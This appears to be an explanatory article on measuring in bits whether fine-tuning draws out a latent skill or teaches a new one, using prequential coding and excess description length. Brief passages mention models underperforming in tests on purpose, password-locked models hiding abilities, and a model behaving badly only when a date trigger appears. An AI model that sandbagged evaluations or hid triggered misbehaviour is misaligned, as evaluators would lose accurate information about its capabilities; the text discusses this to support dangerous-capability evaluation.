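# Measuring in bits whether fine-tuning taught a language model a skill

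## Why a count of fine-tuning examples says little about what they carry

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its main training on a large body of text, usually with a much smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. When a model fails at a task before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, the fine-tuning may have brought out a skill the model already had but did not show under ordinary prompting (a latent skill), which researchers call eliciting, or it may have given the model a skill it lacked, which they call teaching. Test scores from before fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two cases, because a model with a latent skill can score as poorly as a model without the skill.

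People usually judge whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill by counting the examples. If a small number was enough, they conclude that the model already had the skill. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reason this way in *LIMO*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and they concluded that the ability to reason was "already latent within pre-trained models". As a control, they fine-tuned an older Qwen model on the same examples. It had the same size and architecture but poorer mathematical training data, and it reached only 10.0%. So what the model learned before fine-tuning mattered a great deal, but the result does not show that it already had the skill. A student who knows algebra learns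 calculus from a short course faster than one who does not, even though calculus is new to both.

The argument from a small number of examples is older than *LIMO*. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a capable follower of instructions with 1,000 examples, and proposed that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining (the "superficial alignment hypothesis"). Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps rising well past the first few examples, and took this as a sign that the later ones add something. The case for teaching also relies on the number of examples, taking a large one as evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* favours the eliciting view, but gives as the prevailing counterargument the very large fine-tuning sets of earlier open models, among them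 OpenMathInstruct 2, where performance improved with up to 14.3 million instructions.

### Why evaluators need the answer

Developers test models for dangerous skills, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, before they decide how to release them. Prompting can miss a skill the model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A future model might also underperform in tests on purpose. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is a stronger test, and the major laboratories have said they plan to use it.

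But a stronger probe can teach the model the skill it was meant to detect. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses capability evaluations to put an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in deployment, and gives an example in which direct training makes that bound less informative. Suppose the skill is evading safety testing by behaving badly only when the date 2024 appears. Training on that task would probably teach it even to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Evaluators can avoid this by making the training tasks differ from the test tasks, but a model might then hold back only on the test tasks.

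The right response depends on whether a skill is latent or must be taught. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent skill, whereas teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count*, an experimental paper on the same question, reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance when the skill is latent.

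### Tokens, demonstrations, rewards and LoRA

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies demonstrations, which are examples of full responses for the model to imitate, sometimes with every intermediate step. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens in the demonstrations more probable.

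In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, called episodes, and receives a reward after each one. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. LoRA can be used with either kind of training and needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which usually amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters.

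Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Whether a prompt brings out a skill or supplies it depends on how much information the prompt carries, and the same is true of training data.

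### Bits and surprisal

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four equally likely options takes two bits, and a choice among eight takes three. When the options are not equally likely, the quantity to use is surprisal, the number of bits needed to encode an outcome y given the probability that the model assigned to it after the input x:

surprisal(y) = −log₂ p(y | x)

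Suppose the correct answer is three tokens long and the model, reading from left to right, gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 0.15 bits, so the answer's total surprisal is 3.15 bits. Surprisals add up along a text because the probabilities multiply, and the negative base-2 logarithm of their product, 0.1125, is also 3.15.

As Donoway and colleagues note, surprisal is the ordinary training loss of a language model, the cross-entropy, apart from the unit. Training software usually reports the loss in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. Two people with identical copies of a model can send each other a text in about as many bits as its total surprisal by using arithmetic coding, a method that turns good predictions into short messages. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis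 via Task Complexity*, use this method to pack training examples into short programs. Because better predictions make the message shorter, the same example holds different numbers of bits for different models. Anyone reporting a count therefore has to name the starting model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study.

### What the count leaves out

Fine-tuning examples differ greatly in length and in how many bits they can carry. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, since 2 bits are enough to identify any one of four options. A pass-or-fail reward in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit per episode. A worked solution like those in *LIMO* can carry far more, since *LIMO* allows training sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. If a typical solution ran to 5,000 tokens and each token carried half a bit (both figures are assumptions, for scale), one solution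 would carry 2,500 bits and *LIMO*'s 817 solutions would carry about two million. The same number of four-option answers would carry at most 1,634 bits.

Length affects real experiments too. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then fine-tuned them without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans many academic subjects, recovery took a few hundred examples. An evaluator who took one example to mean eliciting a skill and several hundred to mean teaching it would have got MMLU wrong, because the models already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest, without testing it separately, that the length of the answers explains the difference, because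 a full response is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. The gap is much less surprising when measured in bits, since 300 multiple-choice answers hold at most 600 bits, as much as a single 400-token program at 1.5 bits per token.

Length alone overstates the content, though, because much of any text is predictable. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.99 carries 0.014 bits, so ten thousand of them carry about 145 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for the same number of tokens at probability 0.5. Worked solutions contain a good deal of restated problem text, routine algebra and stock phrasing that a capable starting model predicts easily. The number of bits also depends on who wrote the solutions. Ye and colleagues drew candidate solutions from human experts, DeepSeek's R1 model and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they went on to train. A solution that the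 starting model could have written itself tends to have lower surprisal for that model than one of equal length in an unfamiliar style.

Repeated examples also raise N without adding much information. Suppose a demonstration of 100 tokens takes 2 bits per token to encode, or 200 bits in all. If training on it raises the probability of each token to 0.99, an exact copy then takes only about 1.5 bits, yet adding it doubles N. Near-copies behave similarly, so ten thousand word problems that differ only in the names and numbers may hold little more than the first few dozen. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with this. Training on a pool of about 59,000 questions with reasoning traces gave no substantial gain over training on 1,000 selected from it, all with long traces. Redundancy could explain this, but so could other factors, such as the many questions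 in the full pool that the starting model could already solve, and the comparison does not distinguish between them.

Errors in the examples take away information in a way that surprisal alone does not register. Consider yes/no questions where half the correct answers are yes, and suppose that a careless annotator flips 10% of the labels. Each label still costs 1 bit to transmit. Someone who has seen the label remains unsure of the true answer, however, and the remaining uncertainty is

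−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the label carries about 0.53 bits about the truth. A thousand of these labels cost 1,000 bits to send and hold about 530 bits of use. With a flip rate of 50% they would still cost 1,000 bits and hold none. Donoway and colleagues built their measure, excess description length, to subtract the bits that the final model still cannot predict, and on purely random labels its expected value is zero.

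In long demonstrations, it matters where the errors fall. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the *s1* training set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the model still improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. (Ye and colleagues, using a different protocol, scored the same starting model at 16.5%.) A solution with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of tokens of useful method. Greenblatt and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned their password-locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. Performance rose above that of Llama 7B but stayed below the level the password would have unlocked, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. The likely reason is that a weaker model makes mistakes in the method as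 well as in the answer, though neither experiment was designed to check this.

### Comparing bits supplied with bits needed

A sounder test compares the bits that fine-tuning supplied with the bits that the skill needs beyond what the starting model holds. The bits needed are the length of an explanation written for a model with the same general knowledge but without the skill. If the training data fell far short of that length and the model succeeded anyway, the rest came from the starting model. If the data reached it, the examples could have taught the skill, however few they were. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define "bits needed" exactly, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute that minimum, but any program that works puts an upper bound on it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their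 three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Since 545 bytes seems too little to explain both English and arithmetic, most of the skill must have been in the weights. At half a bit per token, a single worked solution of 9,000 tokens carries 4,500 bits, more than that whole program.

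## Measuring a fine-tuning run as a code length

The number of bits in an example depends on the model that predicts it, and fine-tuning changes the model at every step. Adding up every example's surprisal under the starting model would count information repeated across examples in full each time. Donoway and colleagues avoid this by measuring each example's surprisal under the model as it was just before training on that example.

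### From two-part codes to prequential coding

Their method goes back to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats learning as data compression. The best model M of a dataset D is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to write down the model as well as the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help:

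total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

A list of 1,000 yes/no answers, 900 of them yes, takes 1,000 bits to write without a model, or 1 bit per answer. A model that consists only of the share of yes answers takes about 10 bits to write, and the list can then be encoded in about 469 bits, for a total of about 479. A model that contains every answer leaves nothing else to encode, but the model itself takes 1,000 bits, so the total is the same as without a model.

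This two-part form suits neural networks badly because it requires choosing a numerical precision for billions of parameters and then writing each one out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. Prequential ("predictive sequential") coding, which A. Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, avoids writing out the model. The sender encodes each item with a prediction based only on the earlier items, then updates the predictor. The receiver has decoded the same items and can make the same update. For the yes/no list, both sides could predict each answer from the share of yes so far, starting from one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. The whole list then takes about 474 bits, and the sender doesn't need to send the share.

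### Alice sends Bob the labels

Donoway and colleagues explain this for fine-tuning with an example in which Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical copy. Both have the starting model. Bob also has all the inputs, and they have agreed on every detail of the training procedure, including the optimizer (the rule that turns losses into parameter changes), the learning rate (the size of those changes), the order of the examples and the random seeds. Bob lacks only the labels, which for a language model are the responses to the prompts. Each response may be a single letter or a long worked solution.

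Alice encodes the first label by arithmetic coding with the starting model's probabilities, which takes about as many bits as the label's surprisal. Bob's copy of the model gives the same probabilities, so he can decode the label. Both then train on that example in exactly the same way, which keeps their models identical. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, Bob decodes it, both train again, and they continue to the end of the dataset.

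Once Bob receives the last label, he has the model after one pass through the data. If Alice trained for ten passes, Bob can do the other nine himself because he now has all the labels, so later passes add nothing to the message. Nobody has to carry out the exchange, because the message's length is a sum of losses that ordinary training already produces.

### The formulas

Write p₀ for the starting model and pᵢ for the model after training on the first i examples. The prequential description length of n examples is the total surprisal of the labels, each under the model that had not yet trained on it:

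prequential description length = −log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ | xₙ)

The prequential description length is the area under the training loss curve during the first pass. If a run has four examples with losses of 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits on first exposure, the description length is their sum, 18 bits, which is how much information the labels supplied.

Not all of it is of lasting use. Some of the 18 bits describe details that no amount of training could predict, such as the choice between two equally good wordings. Excess description length (EDL) takes these out by subtracting what the final model would still need for the same number of fresh examples:

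EDL = prequential description length − n × test loss

If the final model's loss on fresh examples averages 1.5 bits, encoding four of them would take 6 bits, and the EDL is 18 − 6 = 12 bits. Adding up how far each first-pass loss was above 1.5 bits gives the same result, 6.5 + 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 12. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as the generalizable information the model has absorbed from its training data.

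The 12 bits the model absorbed are different from its gain in performance. Its loss fell from 8 bits on the first example to 1.5 at the end. If the first example was typical, the model now saves about 6.5 bits on every new question, or about 6,500 bits over a thousand questions.

EDL is a modified form of surplus description length, which Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, devised for comparing ways of presenting data to a small classifier. They had noticed that the prequential description length could rank the same candidates differently depending on the size of the dataset. With 60 handwritten digits it favoured features from a network trained on the digits themselves (93.8 nats, against 122.75 for features from a network trained on photographs). With 31,936 digits the photograph features came out far ahead,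 at about 2,165 against 4,898. Whitney and colleagues therefore chose a target loss ε in advance and added up only the loss above it, over an endless supply of data:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on fresh data after training on i examples. Once the loss falls below ε for good, further data adds nothing to the total, so the total measures how many bits it takes to learn the task to a loss of ε. If there is too little data to reach ε, the method gives only a lower limit, as it did for all the candidates at 60 digits.

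Donoway and colleagues restate this quantity for a finite dataset as the prequential description length minus n × L*, where L* is the lowest loss that any parameter setting could achieve. If L* were 1 bit in the four-example run, the surplus would be 18 − 4 = 14 bits. The EDL is 2 bits lower because the final model's loss is half a bit above L* on each of the four examples. The two are equal when training reaches the optimum.

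Nobody knows L* for a large language model, so EDL uses the test loss instead. An evaluator can then compute EDL from the training logs and one evaluation on fresh examples. Training software normally computes each batch's loss before it updates the parameters on that batch, so the logged first-pass loss is the right one to use. If the log gives an average per token, the evaluator has to multiply it by the number of response tokens. For example, a batch with 1,200 response tokens and an average loss of 0.9 nats has a total loss of 1,080 nats, or about 1,558 bits.

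Batch size affects the total because the same model encodes every label in a batch. In the four-example run, updating after every second example might have left the second label at 8 bits and the fourth at 3, for a total of 22 bits. To compare runs of different sizes, Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of examples, response tokens or trainable parameters.

### What Bob can rebuild

So, given the starting model, the inputs and the training procedure, anyone can rebuild the fine-tuned model from no more bits than the prequential description length, plus a bit or two of overhead from the arithmetic coding. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The roughly two million bits estimated earlier for the *LIMO* solutions would fit into about 255 kilobytes, whereas the weights of the model that Ye and colleagues trained on them take about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

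The bound also holds for networks trained from scratch. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what the labels take without a model. The network used for this code classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. So someone who already has the tens of thousands of images needs only 513 more bytes to rebuild a highly accurate digit classifier.

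The code length depends heavily on what Bob already has, including the training procedure. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds the length of the learning algorithm's description before treating the prequential code as a complete description of the data. For a standard optimizer with ordinary settings, this addition is small and nearly the same for every run, but it grows if someone tunes the procedure to the task. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random seeds adds 10 bits, because Alice has to tell Bob which seed was used.

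The bound can also be very loose. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) split the expected length of the prequential code into the unpredictability of the data itself and the model's distance from the best prediction at each step. The first part is present even for a perfect predictor, and it keeps growing with the dataset after the model has stopped learning. When they trained models with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, the prequential code became longer than the parameters written out at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a bound on how much information the models had learned.

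Their alternative requires Alice to send much less. The model being encoded, called the student, generates candidate training texts from a random seed that Alice and Bob share. A teacher model trained on real data picks which candidate the student trains on. Alice sends only the index of that candidate, which takes few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. Per token, this code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential code. However, it describes a student that imitates the teacher rather than the originally trained model. Qiu and colleagues also tested it on training from scratch, not on fine-tuning.

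### Why EDL is an estimate and not a bound

The bound does not carry over to the 12-bit EDL. Bob needs all 18 bits to rebuild the four-example model, because he has to decode the actual labels before he can train on them, and no known 12-bit message would let him rebuild it. Qiu and colleagues make this objection to a close relative of EDL, which subtracts the final model's total surprisal on its *training* labels. They regard that measure as a rough estimate of the information in the model, not backed by a compression method.

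Yang and colleagues call the same difference the regret. They show that, under one condition, the regret averaged over possible datasets is at least the number of bits an observer would need to learn which model training produced. This observer knows the inputs, the training procedure and the general distribution of labels, but not which labels Alice had. The proof requires the final model to give its own training labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer could assign them after inspecting the weights. A model can fail this condition by underfitting, or by memorizing its labels so thoroughly that the weights reveal them. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

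EDL uses fresh examples, whereas the regret uses training labels. Yang and colleagues object that EDL therefore fails to measure the model's complexity from the training run alone. But the test set is an advantage for telling eliciting from teaching, because an evaluator wants to know how much of what the model learned carries over to new questions, and the regret also includes what the model only memorized. Evidence from image classification is consistent with this. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, so networks with more regret tended to generalize worse. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the regret on language models.

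### Random labels

A measure of useful information should be zero when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 four-option questions whose "correct" letters were chosen at random. Earlier letters don't help predict the next one, so each letter takes 2 bits on average to encode when the model first sees it, and the prequential description length is 2,000 bits. New questions of the same kind also take 2 bits each under the final model. The EDL is therefore 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits, even though training may have reduced the loss on the original 1,000 questions to zero. Bob still needs all 2,000 bits, because he cannot reproduce a model that has memorized the random letters without receiving them.

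The argument assumes the model keeps giving roughly even odds on questions it has not seen. A model that has memorized the training letters may instead become confidently wrong on new questions. If its test loss rises to 2.5 bits, the EDL is −500. Donoway and colleagues state that the expected EDL is exactly zero, but they prove this rigorously only for a model that stays calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. For a model that memorizes, they argue only that the effect should be small.

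They also report that in a control from their companion experiments, the EDL fell to near zero when they randomly permuted the labels, though they give no figures. Shuffling preserves the label frequencies, so if the answer key contains more Bs than As, a model can still learn that, and the EDL will be slightly positive.

Qiu and colleagues found the same contrast with their own code. They trained models on five billion tokens each of random strings, images and text. The prequential code gave similar, very large values for all three, whereas their code was short for random strings, longer for images and longest for text.

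### Answer format

Many fine-tuning sets ask for responses in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 7". A model usually learns the form within a few examples, whether or not it can work out the answer. Suppose the fixed words take 12 bits to encode in the first response, 4 in the second and none afterwards, while the digit takes 3.3 bits every time because the model is still guessing. After four examples the prequential description length is 29.2 bits. Subtracting the test loss of 3.3 bits per example leaves an EDL of 16 bits, all of which comes from learning the format.

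Those 16 bits also distort the trend in EDL per example, because they add 4 bits per example after four examples but only 0.16 after a hundred. Donoway and colleagues regard a falling EDL per example as a sign that fine-tuning is eliciting a latent skill, so a model that has learned only the format could appear to have one. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens or converting all outputs to a standard form first. An evaluator can also teach the format beforehand, for instance with a few examples in the prompt.

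However, the sum no longer gives the bound when only answer tokens are scored, because Bob needs every response token that Alice trained on to reproduce her training steps, including the fixed words and any worked steps before the answer. A demonstration may have a one-digit answer and 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and the reasoning can teach the model a great deal. An evaluator therefore needs to report both the prequential description length over all the trained tokens, which measures how much the data could have supplied, and the EDL on the answer tokens, which measures how much better the model became at answering.

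### Learning rate and chance

With the same data and starting model, different training procedures can give different EDLs. Donoway and colleagues show this with simple linear regression and two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. Both runs eventually reach the same optimum, but the slower one predicts worse during training, so its total loss is higher. In the four-example run, a low learning rate might give first-pass losses of 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits, or 26 in all. If many further passes bring the test loss down to the same 1.5 bits, the EDL is 20 bits instead of 12. The two models perform equally well on new questions, so the extra 8 bits reflect only slow training. A learning rate that is too high can also raise the total, because the first few updates may make the model's predictions worse.

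Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing tasks or models. To get an upper bound on the information the data supplied, though, it makes sense to try several procedures. Each one gives a valid message for rebuilding its own final model, so among runs that reach the same performance, the shortest message gives the tightest bound. Keeping the best of 16 settings adds 4 bits to the message to specify which one was used.

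The prequential description length also varies by chance, depending on the order of the examples and on which examples the dataset contains. Donoway and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of EDL grows with the square root of n, so the value per example becomes more reliable as the dataset grows. Four examples, as in the illustration above, would give a very noisy figure. The test set adds further error, because the formula multiplies the test loss by n. If losses on single questions have a standard deviation of 2 bits, an average over 250 test questions has a standard error of about 0.13 bits. With 1,000 training examples, the resulting error in the EDL is about 130 bits, far more than the few bits that *Bits That Count* reports for some latent skills.

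EDL also depends on the test set's content, because it weights what a model learned by how often the test questions require it. A rule that saves 5 bits on 2% of the test questions lowers the average test loss by only 0.1 bits. Training data about a single hazardous technique may therefore give a small EDL on a broad test set even if the model has mastered the technique.

### Negative values

EDL can be negative. If Alice continued the four-example run for fifty passes, until the model had memorized the four responses, its loss on fresh examples might climb to 6 bits each. The EDL would then be 18 − 4 × 6 = −6 bits. A message can't have a negative length, so this value can't be read as an amount of information. It is negative because the final model predicts fresh examples worse than the model did, on average, during its first pass.

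Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no update is expected to raise the loss on fresh data. Sufficiently small learning rates can satisfy this condition, and so can early stopping (ending training before the test loss starts to rise). Very high learning rates and long training on few examples can violate it. Evaluators who fine-tune on a handful of demonstrations are especially likely to train too long on too few examples, so they need to use the lowest test loss in the run rather than the test loss at the last step.

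By contrast, the regret in the same overfitted run would be 18 − 0.4 = 17.6 bits if the training loss were 0.1 bits per label. That is nearly everything Alice sent, because the model has stored nearly all of it. The regret can turn negative when a model has barely learned its training set. Three of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, had negative regret, and all three classified less than a quarter of their training images correctly.

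### Information in the inputs

Bob has the inputs from the beginning, so the code length does not count the information in them. Yang and colleagues follow the same convention on the grounds that supervised learning aims to predict labels from inputs, not the inputs themselves. This is reasonable for classifying photographs, but a language model's prompt can state the method outright, and the code length would not count that information.

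A model that has never seen the invented operation a ⊕ b, defined as the last digit of 3a + b, starts by guessing among ten digits, so each of the first answers carries 3.3 bits. If every training prompt states the rule, a starting model that can do simple arithmetic might give the right digit a probability of 0.95. A hundred answers would then carry only about 7.4 bits in total, even though the prompts contain the entire rule. If the test prompts also state the rule, the low EDL is accurate, because fine-tuning added little and the model's success depends on the prompt. If the test prompts leave it out, the label count may be misleading. Each update depends on the input as well as the label, so training can put part of the rule into the weights even when the loss covers only the answers.

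The label count also leaves out the information in the selection of inputs, because Bob is given the inputs. Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000. There are roughly 2 to the power of 7,300 ways to do that, so specifying their selection takes about 7,300 bits. Most of those bits surely make no difference to what a model learns, but the label count excludes all of them.

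An evaluator can close the gap by having Alice send the inputs too, encoded with the current model. Alice and Bob both have to train on the inputs as well as the responses for repetition to shorten the code. The first statement of the rule would then add its full surprisal, perhaps a few dozen bits, and later copies would add very little. The total would also include the names and numbers in every question, so the bound would be looser, but it would no longer assume that Bob has the inputs.

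Measuring what a prompt contributes at test time, without training, requires a different comparison. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats a model with material in its context and a fine-tuned model as two predictors and scores both by code length, so the effects of prompting and training can be compared on the same scale.

Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning and preference optimization (training on judgements about which of two responses is better) need further work. Both methods train the model on rewards or judgements rather than texts to imitate, so Alice has to send a different message in the protocol.

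## Selecting a skill the model has and spelling out one it lacks

The code length measures how many bits fine-tuning supplied, and a skill needs fewer bits when the starting model already contains more of it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on prompts such as "Translate: dog", each followed by the word in another language. The model can already translate into many languages, but the prompt doesn't specify which one, so the examples only have to identify the language. If the model was never trained on that language, the examples also have to supply its vocabulary and grammar, which takes far more bits.

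### The cost of naming a skill

The prior probability P of a skill is the weight the starting model gives to the possibility that the task calls for that skill. Naming the skill costs

bits to name a skill = −log₂ P

The surprisal formula gives the number of bits needed to select a skill, just as it does for a token. If the model could translate into 1,024 languages and gave them equal weight, naming one would take 10 bits. Naming a language with a weight of one half would take 1 bit, and one with a weight of one in a million about 20. The difficulty of the language doesn't matter, because the model can already translate into it.

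The formula is exact for an idealized learner whose predictions are a weighted average over candidate skills and which adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule. After a set of labels, the weight of a skill becomes

new weight = P × (probability the skill gives the labels) ÷ (probability the model gave the labels)

The first probability is at most 1, and the second is 2 to the power of −S, where S is the total surprisal of the labels. The new weight is therefore at most P × 2^S, so each bit of surprisal can at most double a skill's weight. A skill that starts at 1/1,024 needs ten doublings to reach a weight of 1, so the labels must have a total surprisal of at least 10 bits.

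Since no weight can exceed 1, the same formula also limits S to −log₂ P plus the bits that someone who already knew which skill to use would need to encode the labels. If the skill determines every label, that second part is zero, so S is at most 10 bits even for ten thousand examples. The EDL is then at most 10 bits too, however large the dataset.

Real fine-tuning adjusts parameters by gradient descent and can use more bits than this, for instance when the learning rate is too low. But some evidence suggests that it works by selection. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) tests whether fine-tuning selects and amplifies the relevant capabilities of a pretrained model while inhibiting others. In controlled settings where the networks' internal workings could be examined closely, fine-tuning barely changed the pretrained capabilities,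 and reverse fine-tuning could revive a pretrained capability.

Greenblatt and colleagues found something similar in their password-locked models. Fine-tuning that unlocked one hidden skill could also unlock others, even some locked with different passwords. This is easy to explain as selection, because one change can switch on several skills, but examples of one skill would not normally spell out another.

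### When the skill is not among the candidates

If a model doesn't know a language, the training data has to spell it out. At about 4 bits per letter, a vocabulary of 2,000 five-letter words alone takes 40,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues describe this kind of learning with a task made of K separate concepts, each of which the model has to see at least once. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits whenever it comes up, the EDL levels off at K × Δ once the model has seen them all. With 2,000 words at 20 bits each, that is again 40,000 bits. If examples were drawn at random, the developer would need about 16,400 on average to show every word at least once, but the repeated words would add almost nothing to the EDL.

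Naming a skill and spelling one out can be measured on the same scale, because a description of k bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^−k. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, note that at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. So at most 1,024 skills can have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, and no model can give every skill a short description. But making the list of skills a million times longer adds only about 20 bits to the description needed to choose from it, so a model could hold a billion equally likely skills and each would need only about 30 bits. The unknown language, at 40,000 bits, would have a prior probability of 2^−40,000, which in practice means it is not on the list.

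The number of examples needed grows with the length of the description. Yang, Li and colleagues give a standard guarantee for a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new questions from the same source is at most

(0.693 × k + 3) ÷ n

where k is the length of the correct rule in bits and n the number of examples. For a 10-bit rule, 100 examples guarantee an error rate below 10%. A 40,000-bit rule needs about 280,000 examples for the same guarantee.

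However, the shortest rule that fits the examples may not be the one the developer wanted. In the same paper, models that could see every written step of a multi-step problem learned to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in training, and they failed on modestly longer problems. A developer who supplies very few bits runs a similar risk, because the model may settle on the rule that was most probable beforehand among those that fit.

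### The shortest program for a skill

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. A short program can output "ab" a million times, but a program that outputs a million random letters almost certainly can't be much shorter than the letters themselves. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text when given some other information.

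The ideal measure of a skill is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, given the starting model's weights. If the skill is using a language the model already knows, the program can name that language in the prompt, but for an unknown language it has to include a dictionary and a grammar.

Kolmogorov's definition concerns a single text that the program must reproduce exactly, whereas a skill covers endless possible questions and allows some mistakes, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues set a target score in their measure of the bits needed. They also define how much a model contains about a task, as the difference between two lengths:

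information in the model = (shortest program without the model) − (shortest program with the model)

The program's length without the model matters because a program that uses the model can be short for two reasons. A program that translates into Finnish is short only if it can use a model that knows Finnish. Counting the words in a question takes one line of code with or without a model, so the model contributes almost nothing. So a short program alone doesn't show that the skill was latent in the model.

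No algorithm can compute these lengths in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first text whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that text would then have a short program, which is a contradiction. Trying all shorter programs doesn't work either, because some never stop running and no general method can identify them.

A working program therefore gives only an upper bound, and failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists, so the size of a real skill is hard to estimate. Program length is also too coarse to measure the choice of a skill. In the methods that gave Vergara-Browne and colleagues their shortest programs, the Python script that loads and runs the model took 2,832 to 3,704 bits by itself. Their 4,358-bit program for grade-school mathematics therefore held at most about 1,500 bits of examples or prompt. Choices about how to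 write the script would hide a difference of 3 or 10 bits. Label surprisal avoids this problem because Alice and Bob agree on the training procedure in advance.

### Eight hypotheses and one example

Donoway and colleagues use a model they call hypothesis collapse to explain how a single example can be enough. The learner starts with m equally likely hypotheses about the task, each of which gives a definite answer to every question. An example eliminates the hypotheses that disagree with it. With eight hypotheses, the learner begins with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty.

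In the translation task, the hypotheses could be eight languages. The table gives each language's word for "dog" and the answers to three yes/no questions about that word.

| Language | Word for "dog" | Starts with A–H? | Starts with C or P? | Second letter A, E or O? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | chien | yes | yes | no |
| Italian | cane | yes | yes | yes |
| German | Hund | yes | no | no |
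| Dutch | hond | yes | no | yes |
| Spanish | perro | no | yes | yes |
| Polish | pies | no | yes | no |
| Hungarian | kutya | no | no | no |
| Finnish | koira | no | no | yes |

Suppose first that the label is the translated word, so there are eight possible labels, and the model gives each a probability of 1/8. The label "koira" then has a surprisal of 3 bits and is consistent only with Finnish, so one example is enough to identify the language.

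Now suppose the labels are only yes or no. The answer to the first question is "no", which carries 1 bit and leaves four languages. The second answer leaves Hungarian and Finnish, and the third leaves Finnish. Two yes/no answers have only four possible combinations, so separating eight languages takes at least three answers, and more if the questions are badly chosen.

Donoway and colleagues nevertheless state that a single binary label can supply log₂ m bits about which hypothesis is correct, which would be 3 bits here. They argue that the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis can be that large even when the label's entropy is small. Entropy is the average surprisal of an outcome, and mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a label Y and a hypothesis h,

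I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

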